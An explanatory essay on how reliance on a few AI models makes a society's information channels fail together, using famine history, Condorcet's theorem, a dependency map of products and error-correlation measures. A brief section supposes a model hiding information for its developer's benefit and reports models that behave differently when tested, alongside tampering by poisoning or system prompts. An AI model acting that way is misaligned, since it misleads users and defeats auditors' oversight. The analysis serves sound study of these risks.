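# Correlated failure when a society gets its information through a few AI models

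## Why democratic feedback needs channels that fail separately

Correlated failure occurs when several sources of information go wrong at the same time and in the same way. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several components fail at once, as when a flood disables both the main pump and its backup because they stand in the same basement. Here, a channel is any route by which a person or an official learns about public affairs, such as a newspaper, a neighbour, a laboratory report or a search engine. Democracies rely on having many channels, on the assumption that when one is wrong another will be right. That assumption is harder to defend if most of the channels run through a handful of AI models.

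A growing share of people get information through AI models. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, cite 2025 figures that put weekly use of generative AI for finding information at 24 percent, double the year before, and an estimate that up to 13 percent of eligible British voters used conversational AI during the 2024 general election. They call language models in this role information mediators. A mediator selects, summarises or rewrites information before it reaches the reader. Newspapers and search engines did this before, with their own faults, but a country can have hundreds of newsrooms, and only a few companies build the leading models.

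### The feedback loop, and Sen's argument about famine

In a democracy, people who learn of a harm can complain, organise and vote, and officials respond or lose office to someone who will. People need channels to learn of the harm, especially when it has not touched them. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, by the economists Besley and Burgess, models this formally. In the model, people hit by a drought or flood can see for themselves whether help arrived. Others who might be hit next time can learn this only from the media, and their votes matter because the victims alone are too few to decide an election.

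The best-known argument for democratic feedback is Amartya Sen's observation, in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He mainly contrasts India after independence with China, where the famine of 1958–61 killed nearly 30 million people while the government did not correct its policies for three years. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has a strong reason to act, and famines are easy to prevent once a government tries.

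This argument involves two mechanisms, pressure and knowledge. On pressure, Sen (1987) points out in *Food and Freedom* that British India had detailed famine codes from the 1880s, yet officials who knew about the famine in Bengal in 1943 did nothing and never declared it, because a declaration would have obliged them to act. On knowledge, Sen (1998) writes in *Insurance Against Famine* that the absence of free news misled the Chinese government itself. It believed the rosy reports of local party officials, and as the famine neared its peak it thought it had 100 million metric tons more grain than it did.

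So the argument assumes that newspapers have a legal right to publish and can find out, and print, what the government would rather not hear. It also assumes that their information does not come from the reports that have already misled the ministry, because a free press that reprinted the party's grain figures would have prevented nothing.

Besley and Burgess tested part of this argument with data from sixteen Indian states from 1958 to 1992. Where newspaper circulation was at the median, a 10 percent fall in food production was associated with a 1 percent rise in public food distribution. At the 75th percentile of circulation, the same fall was associated with a 2.28 percent rise. Papers in regional languages accounted for the effect, while circulation in English and Hindi, the languages with national reach, made no significant difference. Besley and Burgess measured circulation, not independence,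 so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that having reporters close to the event matters more than the quantity of news.

Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, cites the Bihar famine of 1966–67 against Sen's claim and objects that the claim rests partly on assumptions about human motivation. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes a famine that killed thousands of people in a country with competitive elections and a fairly free press. He blames corruption and, above all, the government's bad relations with the foreign donors it depended on, who did not answer to Malawian voters. He also describes an error that two institutions shared because one relied on the other. The Ministry of Agriculture published inflated estimates of the cassava crop, and the American-funded early-warning network, which was meant to catch such shortages,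 adopted them uncritically. As late as January 2002, the network still reported an overall food surplus. Meanwhile, cassava prices were rising along with maize prices, which was evidence of scarcity that did not depend on the ministry's estimates.

### What Condorcet's theorem requires

A general result from 1785 explains why the second institution added so little. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of them correct. Suppose each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Then the group becomes more reliable as it grows, approaching certainty. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that twenty independent advisers, each right nine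 times in ten, produce a correct majority more than 99.999 percent of the time.

The theorem covers only questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a town's water is safe to drink. Whether the town should spend its money on pipes or schools mostly isn't that kind of question, but voters can hardly judge it well if they are wrong about the water.

Independence is the condition that fails in practice; Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a common cause is enough to correlate votes, even among voters who seem independent because they never meet and cast secret ballots. If they all heard the same lying witness, they will tend to be wrong together.

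Adding voters does not fix this. When the shared evidence misleads, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so every additional voter makes a wrong majority more likely. Even a very large crowd therefore cannot be right more often than its shared evidence points the right way (the arithmetic is in a later section). On this basis, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

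Sasahara and colleagues note that, from the outside, a panel of advisers who are all wrong looks exactly like a panel who are all right. But their model offers a clue in how often advisers disagree. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time would split, with at least two on each side, about 61 percent of the time. Advisers who almost never disagree may be facing easy questions, or they may not be independent.

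### How an assistant produces an answer

Whether two AI answers are independent depends on where their errors come from, and there are several places to look.

A developer first trains a language model by having a program predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusting the program's internal numbers until the predictions improve. The developer then tunes the model, a step also called post-training, using worked examples, human ratings or the outputs of other models. Efforts to improve these systems increasingly focus on post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international scientific assessment. The trained language model underneath a product is its base model, and several products with different names often share one.

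The company that runs a product, its operator, then adds standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Users seldom see these instructions, which are called a system prompt. A news site might use them to require short answers in plain language.

Many assistants then perform retrieval, searching for and reading pages before they answer. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search providers, looks at the results and may then send narrower queries. The model therefore helps determine which evidence its answer draws on.

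In the last stage, writing, the model combines the retrieved text with what it learned in training. Peters and colleagues tested this stage by asking three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They supplied the evidence themselves, degraded it in controlled ways, and scored the answers on a combination of accuracy, impartiality and suitable confidence. On the German material, the models averaged 97 percent when the evidence was clear, 86 when the relevant passage was missing, 85 when it was vague and 80 when a second passage contradicted it. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because smaller language models did the scoring. Still, the models did worse with the kind of evidence an alarm most depends on, since early evidence of a public danger is usually thin, vague or disputed.

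### Three kinds of dependence

An invented case shows how channels can lose their independence. A solvent from a disused factory seeps into a town's wells. It has no taste, and the illness it causes takes years to appear, so nobody will notice it without testing. The water utility's laboratory detects it, and the utility prints the reading in a table deep inside its annual report. In its press release, the utility says only that the year went well. A parent, the last reporter at the local paper, and an aide to the councillor responsible for water each ask an AI assistant to summarise what the utility has published.

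**Many people use one model.** The three assistants have different brands but run on the same base model, which tends to skip tables in long documents, so all three summaries leave out the solvent. Their wording differs, so when the reporter compares notes with the aide, two sources seem to agree. The effective number of channels is the number of independent channels that would be as informative as the correlated ones in use, and in this town it is close to one. In an experiment reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group was no more accurate than a single copy.

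**Different models make the same error.** Now suppose the three people use assistants from three rival companies, and all three assistants find the table. Regulators lowered the legal limit for the solvent last year, but most of the web pages in the companies' training data that mention the limit still give the old one. Each model compares the reading with the old limit and reports that the water is safe.

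Error correlation measures this kind of dependence by how far two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance predicts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training text, similar tuning on human feedback and a common architecture as causes. Part of the correlation probably comes from the questions, because an event that surprised everyone would give even two unconnected forecasters the same error. This makes "beyond chance" hard to define. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will often agree without any meaningful dependence between them.

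**Different models read the same source.** Finally, suppose that all three models can read tables and know the new limit, but the utility posted its annual report as a scanned image that search engines never indexed. The press release is the only page they can find, and all three assistants summarise it faithfully. The town's water has become a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever is there. Shared search services can spread such a gap across products. For instance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that ChatGPT may send queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing, so a page missing from Bing's index may be missing from both companies' answers.

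In every version, nobody raises the alarm, and the silence then looks like evidence that nothing is wrong. The parent doesn't complain and the reporter writes nothing, so the councillor sees an empty inbox, asks the aide, hears that all is well, and reasonably concludes that there is no problem. The Chinese grain estimate went wrong in a similar way, though in this case nobody lied.

The three versions need different remedies. An assistant with another base model might have caught the table that the shared model skipped, but it would not have helped with the outdated limit or the unindexed report. For the unindexed report, provenance (the record of where a claim originated and what handled it on the way) would have shown the reporter that three reassuring answers came from one press release. For the outdated limit, the town needed independent verification, which means checking a claim against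 evidence that did not pass through the mediator being checked, for example by phoning the regulator. Testing the tap water at an outside laboratory and comparing the result with the regulator's current limit would have exposed the problem in all three versions.

Failures can become correlated even when everyone chooses sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) formal work on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A newsroom that picks the most accurate assistant on the market is behaving sensibly, and so is its competitor that picks the same one. However, a very accurate shared model may still beat several poor independent ones.

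### Error, tampering and a model's own aims

So far every failure in the town has been unintentional, including the omission of the solvent. Such errors occur wherever the model or its sources happen to be weak, and ordinary testing on a good sample of questions has a fair chance of finding them.

Deliberate tampering is different because a person picks the target. The factory's former owner could fill the data void with pages declaring the water clean, which AI assistants would then retrieve. An operator could use the system prompt to steer an assistant away from the subject, and someone with access to the training process could train the model itself to avoid it. Average accuracy is a very poor measure of this risk, because a tampered model may answer ten thousand test questions correctly and fail only on this town's water, in the month before an election.

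A model might also pursue an unintended aim that it acquired in training. If a model had come to favour its developer's growth, and the solvent came from the developer's own data centre, the model might leave out the reading without being told to. This possibility is the most speculative, but it is also the hardest to rule out by testing. Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* summarises a 2026 assessment which found that invented answers had become less common, but that some models could tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Such a model may answer the water question correctly when an auditor asks it but not when the parent does.

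## Tracing which public channels depend on which models

To measure how often two channels fail together, someone must first record what each one runs on. A dependency map does this in a table, with one row for each channel people in a given place use and one column for each component that could carry a fault into it. For AI products, the useful columns are the base model, the owner of the system prompt, the search index (the stored catalogue of web pages that a search engine consults), the main sources, and the hosting company, whose computers run the model.

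Each component spreads a different kind of fault, as the example of the town's wells showed for base models and search indexes. An operator's instruction to avoid a subject affects only that operator's products, while an error in a newspaper can reach every assistant that relies on it. Hosting failures are the least deceptive because an offline assistant gives no answer rather than a wrong one, but an outage on polling day could still leave people without the address of their polling station.

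Within each column of the map, channels that share an entry form a group, and the number of groups is an upper limit on how many independent channels a voter has for that kind of fault. The actual number may be lower because products with no entries in common can still make the same mistakes. The count will differ from column to column, so no single number covers every kind of fault.

The map is hard to fill in. AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose sources, as the researcher Rafael Batista points out in NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026). Much of the evidence therefore comes from help pages, press releases, court testimony and traffic experiments, which vary a lot in quality. Every entry should list its date and evidence, and entries marked "unknown" should be treated as "possibly shared".

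### Which products share a base model

The best-documented overlap is between ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and other office software. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announces that OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models became available in Copilot on 20 November. An office worker who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may therefore be getting both answers from OpenAI's models.

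The model behind a product can change within months. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026) recounts that Microsoft made Anthropic's Claude the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026, then two months later made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model across Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot's chat. A map of these dependencies drawn in June would have put part of Copilot in a different group from ChatGPT, and by August it would have been wrong. Microsoft built Copilot Cowork, which handles longer tasks, with Anthropic. At launch it used the same harness (the software that feeds a model its tasks and carries out its actions) as Anthropic's own product. Once GPT-5.6 became the preferred model there too, OpenAI's model was running inside software developed with Anthropic.

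Microsoft also has its own models. According to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, they handle tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, a small fraction of the total. Microsoft wants to increase that share, mainly to save money. A third base model in Copilot would add some variety, but it is uncertain how much, because Microsoft trained its models partly on Common Crawl, a collection of freely accessible web pages, some outdated, that its competitors also use.

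Google's Gemini model has spread less visibly. It runs the Gemini app, and Fortune (2024) reported that Google also uses it to write the summaries in its search results. In January 2026, Google and Apple said in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Gemini and help power a new version of Siri. Apple says the five resulting models were "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and started from a common foundation before Apple adapted each one to its task. The most capable of them runs partly on chips in Google's data centres.

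It is unclear whether Siri and Gemini belong in the same group. Apple did a good deal of its own tuning, using worked examples and rounds of trial and reward, and tuning can change which questions a model gets wrong. But Siri probably inherited some of what Gemini had learned, including its mistakes. It is safer to record them as related and then test whether they fail on the same questions.

### Which products search the same index

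Assistants with different models can still read the same pages. Microsoft sells a grounding service, which finds evidence on the web and passes it to a model. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* claims that this service already supplies most of the world's major AI assistants, though it names only Copilot and ChatGPT. Microsoft says in its announcement that the current version, Web IQ, starts from Bing's global index. According to a Microsoft support page, Copilot's chat turns the user's question into a short query and sends it to Bing.

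Web IQ converts questions and passages of text into long lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and then looks for the passages closest to the question. It can send the model only those passages, without the rest of the page, so that the model has less to read. Errors in these steps affect every customer. If the conversion places "is the water safe?" far from a table of chemical readings, no assistant that relies on it will retrieve the table. And if the crawler, the program that collects web pages, never found the utility's annual report, no later step can recover it, as Microsoft's engineers write.

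ChatGPT's searches are harder to map because they seem to draw on several indexes. The most detailed account is *ChatGPT built its own search index* by Rudzki, who works for Peec AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring how brands appear in AI answers. He writes that between 21 May and 21 July 2026, the data ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers included a field giving the origin of search results. Of its four values, one was Labrador, OpenAI's own index, and the other three were outside services that scrape (automatically copy) search results, including Google's. His colleague Malte Landwehr chose a website that got no visitors from search, asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days, and found that Google's statistics for the site spiked on those days.

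Search Engine Land reported in 2025 that OpenAI had used SerpApi, a firm that scrapes Google, and that SerpApi's other customers reportedly included Meta, Apple and Perplexity. In November 2026, Microsoft still listed ChatGPT among the assistants that Web IQ powers. OpenAI will probably keep relying on outside search providers. Rudzki cites testimony from Google's antitrust trial in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had hoped to answer 80 percent of queries from its own index by the end of 2023. Turley also said the company would need at least five years to learn whether 100 percent was possible, even with Google's index data.

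Because ChatGPT draws on several indexes, a missing page matters only if it is missing from all of them. If Bing has never indexed the utility's report, ChatGPT may still find it through Google or Labrador. But using several indexes also makes ChatGPT more exposed to false pages, since a planted page declaring the water clean needs to rank highly in only one. An auditor should therefore count shared indexes differently for missing pages than for false ones.

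Users also introduce some variety without knowing it. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the product may use a person's approximate location and saved memories when it rewrites a question into search queries. Two neighbours who type the same question can therefore get different evidence, which makes it harder for an auditor to reproduce what either of them saw.

### Which newspapers the answers rest on

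The best public data on the sources column come from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. Its paper *Revealed* put 100 news queries to four tools (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results) and analysed more than 2,500 links. The BBC, Britain's most used and most trusted news outlet, did not appear in any answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but AI Overviews used it for 52.5 percent of the news queries that produced an overview, and Perplexity used it for 36 percent. The Guardian appeared in 58 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 53 percent of Gemini's. Of the other national papers, the Telegraph appeared in 4 percent of ChatGPT's answers, the Sun in 1 percent and the Daily Mail in none.

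The same study's figures are lower when it counts links instead of answers. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that the BBC received 41 percent of the news links in AI Overviews and 31 percent in Perplexity, while the Guardian received 37 percent in Gemini and 27 percent in ChatGPT. On average, a single outlet received about a third of a tool's news links. These shares better indicate how much other reporting was cited alongside that outlet's, but the share of answers is a better guide to how widely one newspaper's error could spread.

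Gemini and AI Overviews come from the same company and apparently from the same family of models, but they drew most on different newspapers, probably for legal and commercial reasons. At the time, a publisher could withdraw from Gemini without affecting its place in Google's search results, but could not do the same with AI Overviews. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, whereas the Guardian has a paid agreement with OpenAI. Contracts and blocking therefore shape the sources column at least as much as the model does, and an assistant's news sources can change within a day when it gains a licence. On 30 November 2026, Apple announced agreements that let Siri draw on the BBC, the Guardian, the Associated Press and more than a dozen other publishers, according to NDTV Profit's *Apple Expands Siri AI's Access To Global News*.

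IPPR calls its test small-scale. Google showed an overview for only 61 of the 100 queries, so the 52.5 percent amounts to 32 answers. IPPR ran the test in October and November 2025, so it is also a year old. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the queries, which covered sport and celebrities as well as politics. An election authority could repeat the test in a few days with questions that voters in its area ask, and the result would be more useful than IPPR's national averages.

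### Six channels, two or three models

Suppose that the parent in the town with the tainted wells is unusually careful and consults six channels before a council election: ChatGPT at home, Copilot at work, the summary above Google's search results, the Gemini app, Siri in the car, and a neighbour who follows local politics. The parent hears from all six that the water is fine, but the neighbour had asked ChatGPT that morning.

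| Channel | Base model | System prompt owner | Search index | Main news sources | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's GPT | OpenAI | OpenAI's own, plus results from Microsoft and Google | Guardian, Reuters, Independent | Mainly Microsoft |
| Copilot | GPT preferred, others available | Microsoft | Bing | Unknown | Microsoft, partly OpenAI |
| Google's search summary | Gemini | Google | Google | BBC | Google |
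| Gemini app | Gemini | Google | Google | Guardian | Google |
| Siri | Apple's models, built on Gemini | Apple | Unknown | Licensed publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian | The phone, Apple and Google |
| Neighbour | GPT, through ChatGPT | OpenAI | As ChatGPT | As ChatGPT | As ChatGPT |

The six channels fall into two groups by model, GPT and Gemini, or three if Apple's tuning made Siri different enough to count separately. If GPT tends to skip tables, three of the parent's channels will tend to miss the same information. The system prompt column is more reassuring because it lists four owners, so an instruction from Microsoft to avoid local controversies would affect only Copilot.

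The channels can't be sorted into separate groups by index, because ChatGPT draws on several. A false page that ranked highly on Google could reach the search summary, the Gemini app, ChatGPT and, through ChatGPT, the neighbour. Neither the Guardian nor the BBC has written about the town's water, so they hardly matter for this question. All six answers may rest on the utility's press release. If they do, an error in it could appear in all six, and the parent would be no better protected against it than with one channel.

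A map would most easily miss the neighbour's row. Surveys and market data can show which apps people use, but they can't show which conversations, newsletters or local news stories began as a question to a chatbot, which requires asking people where they got their information.

### How many people rely on these channels

A fault also matters more when more people depend on the channels it affects. Published estimates of that dependence range from 1 to 60 percent of the public, mostly because the questions are worded differently.

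*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, about half of whom use chatbots. Forty-four percent of the adults use ChatGPT, which is roughly nine in ten chatbot users, though some also use others. Gemini follows with 24 percent, then Copilot with 17, Meta AI with 14, Grok with 8 and Claude with 6. A fault in OpenAI's models therefore affects a product that most American chatbot users use.

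Far fewer people use chatbots for public affairs. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on surveys in dozens of countries, found that 10 percent of people use them for news in a given week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and that 1 percent call AI their main source. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8 percent of the 5,273 adults surveyed three weeks before the midterms were using chatbots to learn about the elections. Pew's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) found that only 1 percent learned the results mainly from a chatbot, compared with 29 percent from television and 14 percent from search engines.

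A question about someone's main source allows one answer, so a channel that half the country used as a second source would score zero. Asking about "news" also lowers the count. In the February survey, 13 percent of adults said they used chatbots to get news but 42 percent used them to search for information, and someone who asks how a councillor voted may well count that as information rather than news.

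The answer options also affect the result. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) offered a scale, and 2 percent of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely, for a total of 25 percent. The 13 percent came from a yes-or-no question asked six months later, when chatbots were more popular. Many people who would have chosen "rarely" probably said no when they had only two choices.

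The widest gap may have a similar explanation. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56 percent of adults never use chatbots to learn about politics. That leaves up to 44 percent who use them for this at least occasionally, more than five times the 8 percent Pew found in October. But Verasight asked about politics in general, while Pew asked about one set of elections at that moment. In May, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. This figure measures intentions, which often exceed behaviour, and registered voters are also more political than adults as a whole.

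The largest exposure comes through ordinary search, which these chatbot questions don't cover. In the February survey, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10 percent were not sure whether they did (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the Caucus AI poll, 62 percent of voters expected to use Google to learn about candidates, but it is unknown how many of their searches produce a summary. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches summaries off for some queries about breaking news and shows them for background questions, so a search for last night's election results may bring up newspaper headlines, while a search for a candidate's record brings up a summary by Gemini.

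The number of people at risk depends on the error and where it appears. If chatbots gave out a wrong polling place, the people directly at risk would be those who ask them about voting logistics. Of the people Pew found using chatbots for election information, 40 percent asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. That is about 3 percent of American adults, or more than eight million people. If the error appeared in Google's summaries, many times more people could be at risk.

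The kinds of questions people ask chatbots matter as much as the number of people asking. Of Pew's election users, 71 percent had asked a chatbot whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate, and a third of the Reuters Institute's chatbot news users ask a chatbot to assess the reliability of a source. These people use chatbots to check their other channels, so a faulty chatbot can also lead them to reject a true newspaper report or accept a false one. But the Reuters Institute's data show that such users tend to be keen followers of news, so they presumably have more to compare an answer with.

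Voters probably have the least protection from chatbot errors in local contests. Several told NPR that they rely on chatbots for minor races, which get little news coverage. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration, it replied that one Senate candidate had published little on the subject, so it had avoided assigning her the standard Democratic position. This was a sensible way to handle the lack of information. If it had guessed instead, Johnson would have had few other sources to check the answer against.

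A national average can hide a generation with far fewer channels that don't depend on AI models. Only 7 percent of Americans under 30 learned the midterm results mainly from television, compared with 58 percent of those over 64. Across the countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 17 percent of the youngest group use chatbots for news each week, compared with 5 percent of the oldest.

Public surveys also count a reporter and a retired teacher equally, although the reporter informs many more people. Thirty-eight percent of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work. If one of them is the last reporter at a local paper, a chatbot's error can reach every reader, including those who have never used one. A useful map therefore lists newsrooms, councillors' offices and election officials separately, weighted by the number of people who depend on them.

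### The route back to government

Officials also need feedback from citizens, which reaches them through letters, opinion surveys and public consultations. AI models now write, answer and summarise all of these, so these channels need mapping too.

*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Each email took a position on one of six issues, such as gun control or schools. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails less often, but the difference was less than two percentage points, which suggests they had trouble recognising them. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so a legislator now has even less chance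 of telling from the text whether a constituent wrote it.

An AI assistant can help people with little schooling or little English explain a real grievance clearly to their legislators. But legislators also use the number and variety of letters they receive to judge how widespread a concern is, and one person can now use a language model to produce many varied letters.

An official who distrusts the letters might turn to opinion surveys, which have the same weakness. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that takes on an invented person's age, income and politics, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading speed, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks that survey companies use to catch careless or automated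 respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have changed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls from the 2024 presidential race.

The numbers are so small partly because the race was close, and Westwood showed that someone could do this but didn't measure how often it happens. The damage also doesn't require anyone to plan it. People who are paid to answer surveys have a reason to let a chatbot answer for them, and if a few hundred used the same chatbot, the pollster would be counting one model's answers several hundred times.

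Officials can also use a model to process the responses to a public consultation. The British government's Consult tool drafts a list of themes from the free-text answers to consultations on proposed policies. Officials revise the list, and the tool then assigns each answer to a theme. Its first live trial, in 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials checked the tool's work against their own and found the differences had little effect on the ranking of the themes. Later that year the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. The government expects such tools to save officials about 75,000 days of work a year.

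Those comparisons test only whether the tool sorts answers as a person would, so they cannot show whether people came up with their answers independently. In 2025 the Guardian reported that Humphrey, the set of civil service tools that includes Consult, runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Citizens are likely to use assistants from the same companies when they write in.

Suppose fifty residents of the town each want to make one point to the council about the water. Ten complain of headaches, ten of cost, ten of the smell near the factory, and ten of slow replies from the utility, while ten quote the solvent reading from the annual report. All fifty ask the same assistant to write their letters, and its model tends to replace figures with general statements. The ten letters about the reading therefore express only general concern. The council then uses the same model to summarise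 the letters, and the summary lists the other four problems. An official who compares the summary with the letters will find it accurate, because the letters had already left out the reading.

A different model at the council's end would not have helped these ten residents, because the reading was gone before the letters arrived, and it might have dropped a second point, such as the smell. When two models work in sequence, the second can lose more information but can't restore what the first dropped, so using different models doesn't protect against the loss. Using a different model does help the residents who wrote without an assistant, because their letters still contain the reading and a summariser with a different weakness might include it.

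Using the same model to write and sort letters could also distort how much weight each letter gets. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. Sorting letters is a different task, but if the bias carries over, a resident's own untidy account would count for less than a polished letter from the assistant, even though the untidy account is more likely to contain something the model didn't supply.

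The council can fill in its own entry on the map from the contract for its summarising tool, which should name the base model. Its consultation form can ask respondents whether they used an AI assistant and, if so, which one.

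## Measuring whether different models make the same mistakes

A dependency map can show that two assistants are related, as Siri and Gemini are, but an auditor has to test them to find out whether they make the same mistakes. The auditor asks both models the same set of questions with known answers and compares the results. Deciding what to count is the hard part, because the obvious measure, how often the models agree, reveals little about their mistakes.

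### Three ways to count agreement

Suppose that an auditor asks two models ten multiple-choice questions about local government, each with four options.

| Question | Correct answer | Model X | Model Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Both right |
| 2 | C | C | C | Both right |
| 3 | B | B | B | Both right |
| 4 | D | D | D | Both right |
| 5 | A | A | A | Both right |
| 6 | B | B | D | Only X right |
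| 7 | C | A | C | Only Y right |
| 8 | D | B | B | Both wrong, same answer |
| 9 | A | C | C | Both wrong, same answer |
| 10 | C | D | A | Both wrong, different answers |

Overall agreement is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. X and Y match on questions 1 to 5, 8 and 9, so their overall agreement is 70 percent.

Agreement when both models are wrong counts only the questions that both got wrong, which are questions 8, 9 and 10. The models chose the same wrong option on two of the three, or 67 percent.

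The third measure compares this 67 percent with a chance baseline. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. The excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess, is (0.67 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models match no more often than chance, and a score of 1 means they always make the same mistake.

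Overall agreement is a misleading measure of shared mistakes. Suppose both companies release updates that correct only their models' answers to questions 8 and 9. The two shared mistakes are gone, but overall agreement is still 70 percent because the models now give the same right answers to those questions.

Overall agreement also rises as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two independent models with 90 percent accuracy will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, because both are usually right. With 50 percent accuracy, the minimum is 25 percent. A regulator who tracked overall agreement could conclude that models were becoming dangerously alike when they were only becoming more accurate.

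Agreement when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both models fail. X and Y each get four of the ten questions wrong, so if their errors were independent, they would both fail on 1.6 questions on average. They actually both fail on three. Error correlation measures this tendency to fail together (it is 0.58 here), though it counts question 10 as a shared failure even though the answers differ. A voter who checks one assistant against the other would see from the conflicting answers to question 10 that at least one is wrong, but would get no such warning on questions 8 and 9, where the wrong answers match.

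Ten questions are far too few to show whether two models make the same mistakes. If both models miss the same three questions, and each picks at random among three wrong answers, they will match at least twice about 26 percent of the time. The test depends on how many questions both models get wrong, and accurate models produce few of these. Two independent models with 95 percent accuracy would both fail on only two or three questions in a thousand, so testing them requires either a very long list of questions or a very hard one.

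### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues applied these measures to more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance.

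The excess over chance was similar, about 0.40 on Helm and 0.34 on Hugging Face, although the two raw figures look far apart. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would by chance.

Some pairs of models almost always agreed when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An auditor who finds such a pair should put both products in one group on the dependency map, even if the companies deny a connection.

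Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture (the basic design of the network). More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when models had the same developer, and more than 5 points higher with a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy. On Hugging Face, the figures were about 7 points for the same developer and 1 for accuracy. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and also found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose. If this holds for the assistants on sale, two competing newsrooms that each buy one of the most accurate will tend to share more errors than if they had bought less accurate ones.

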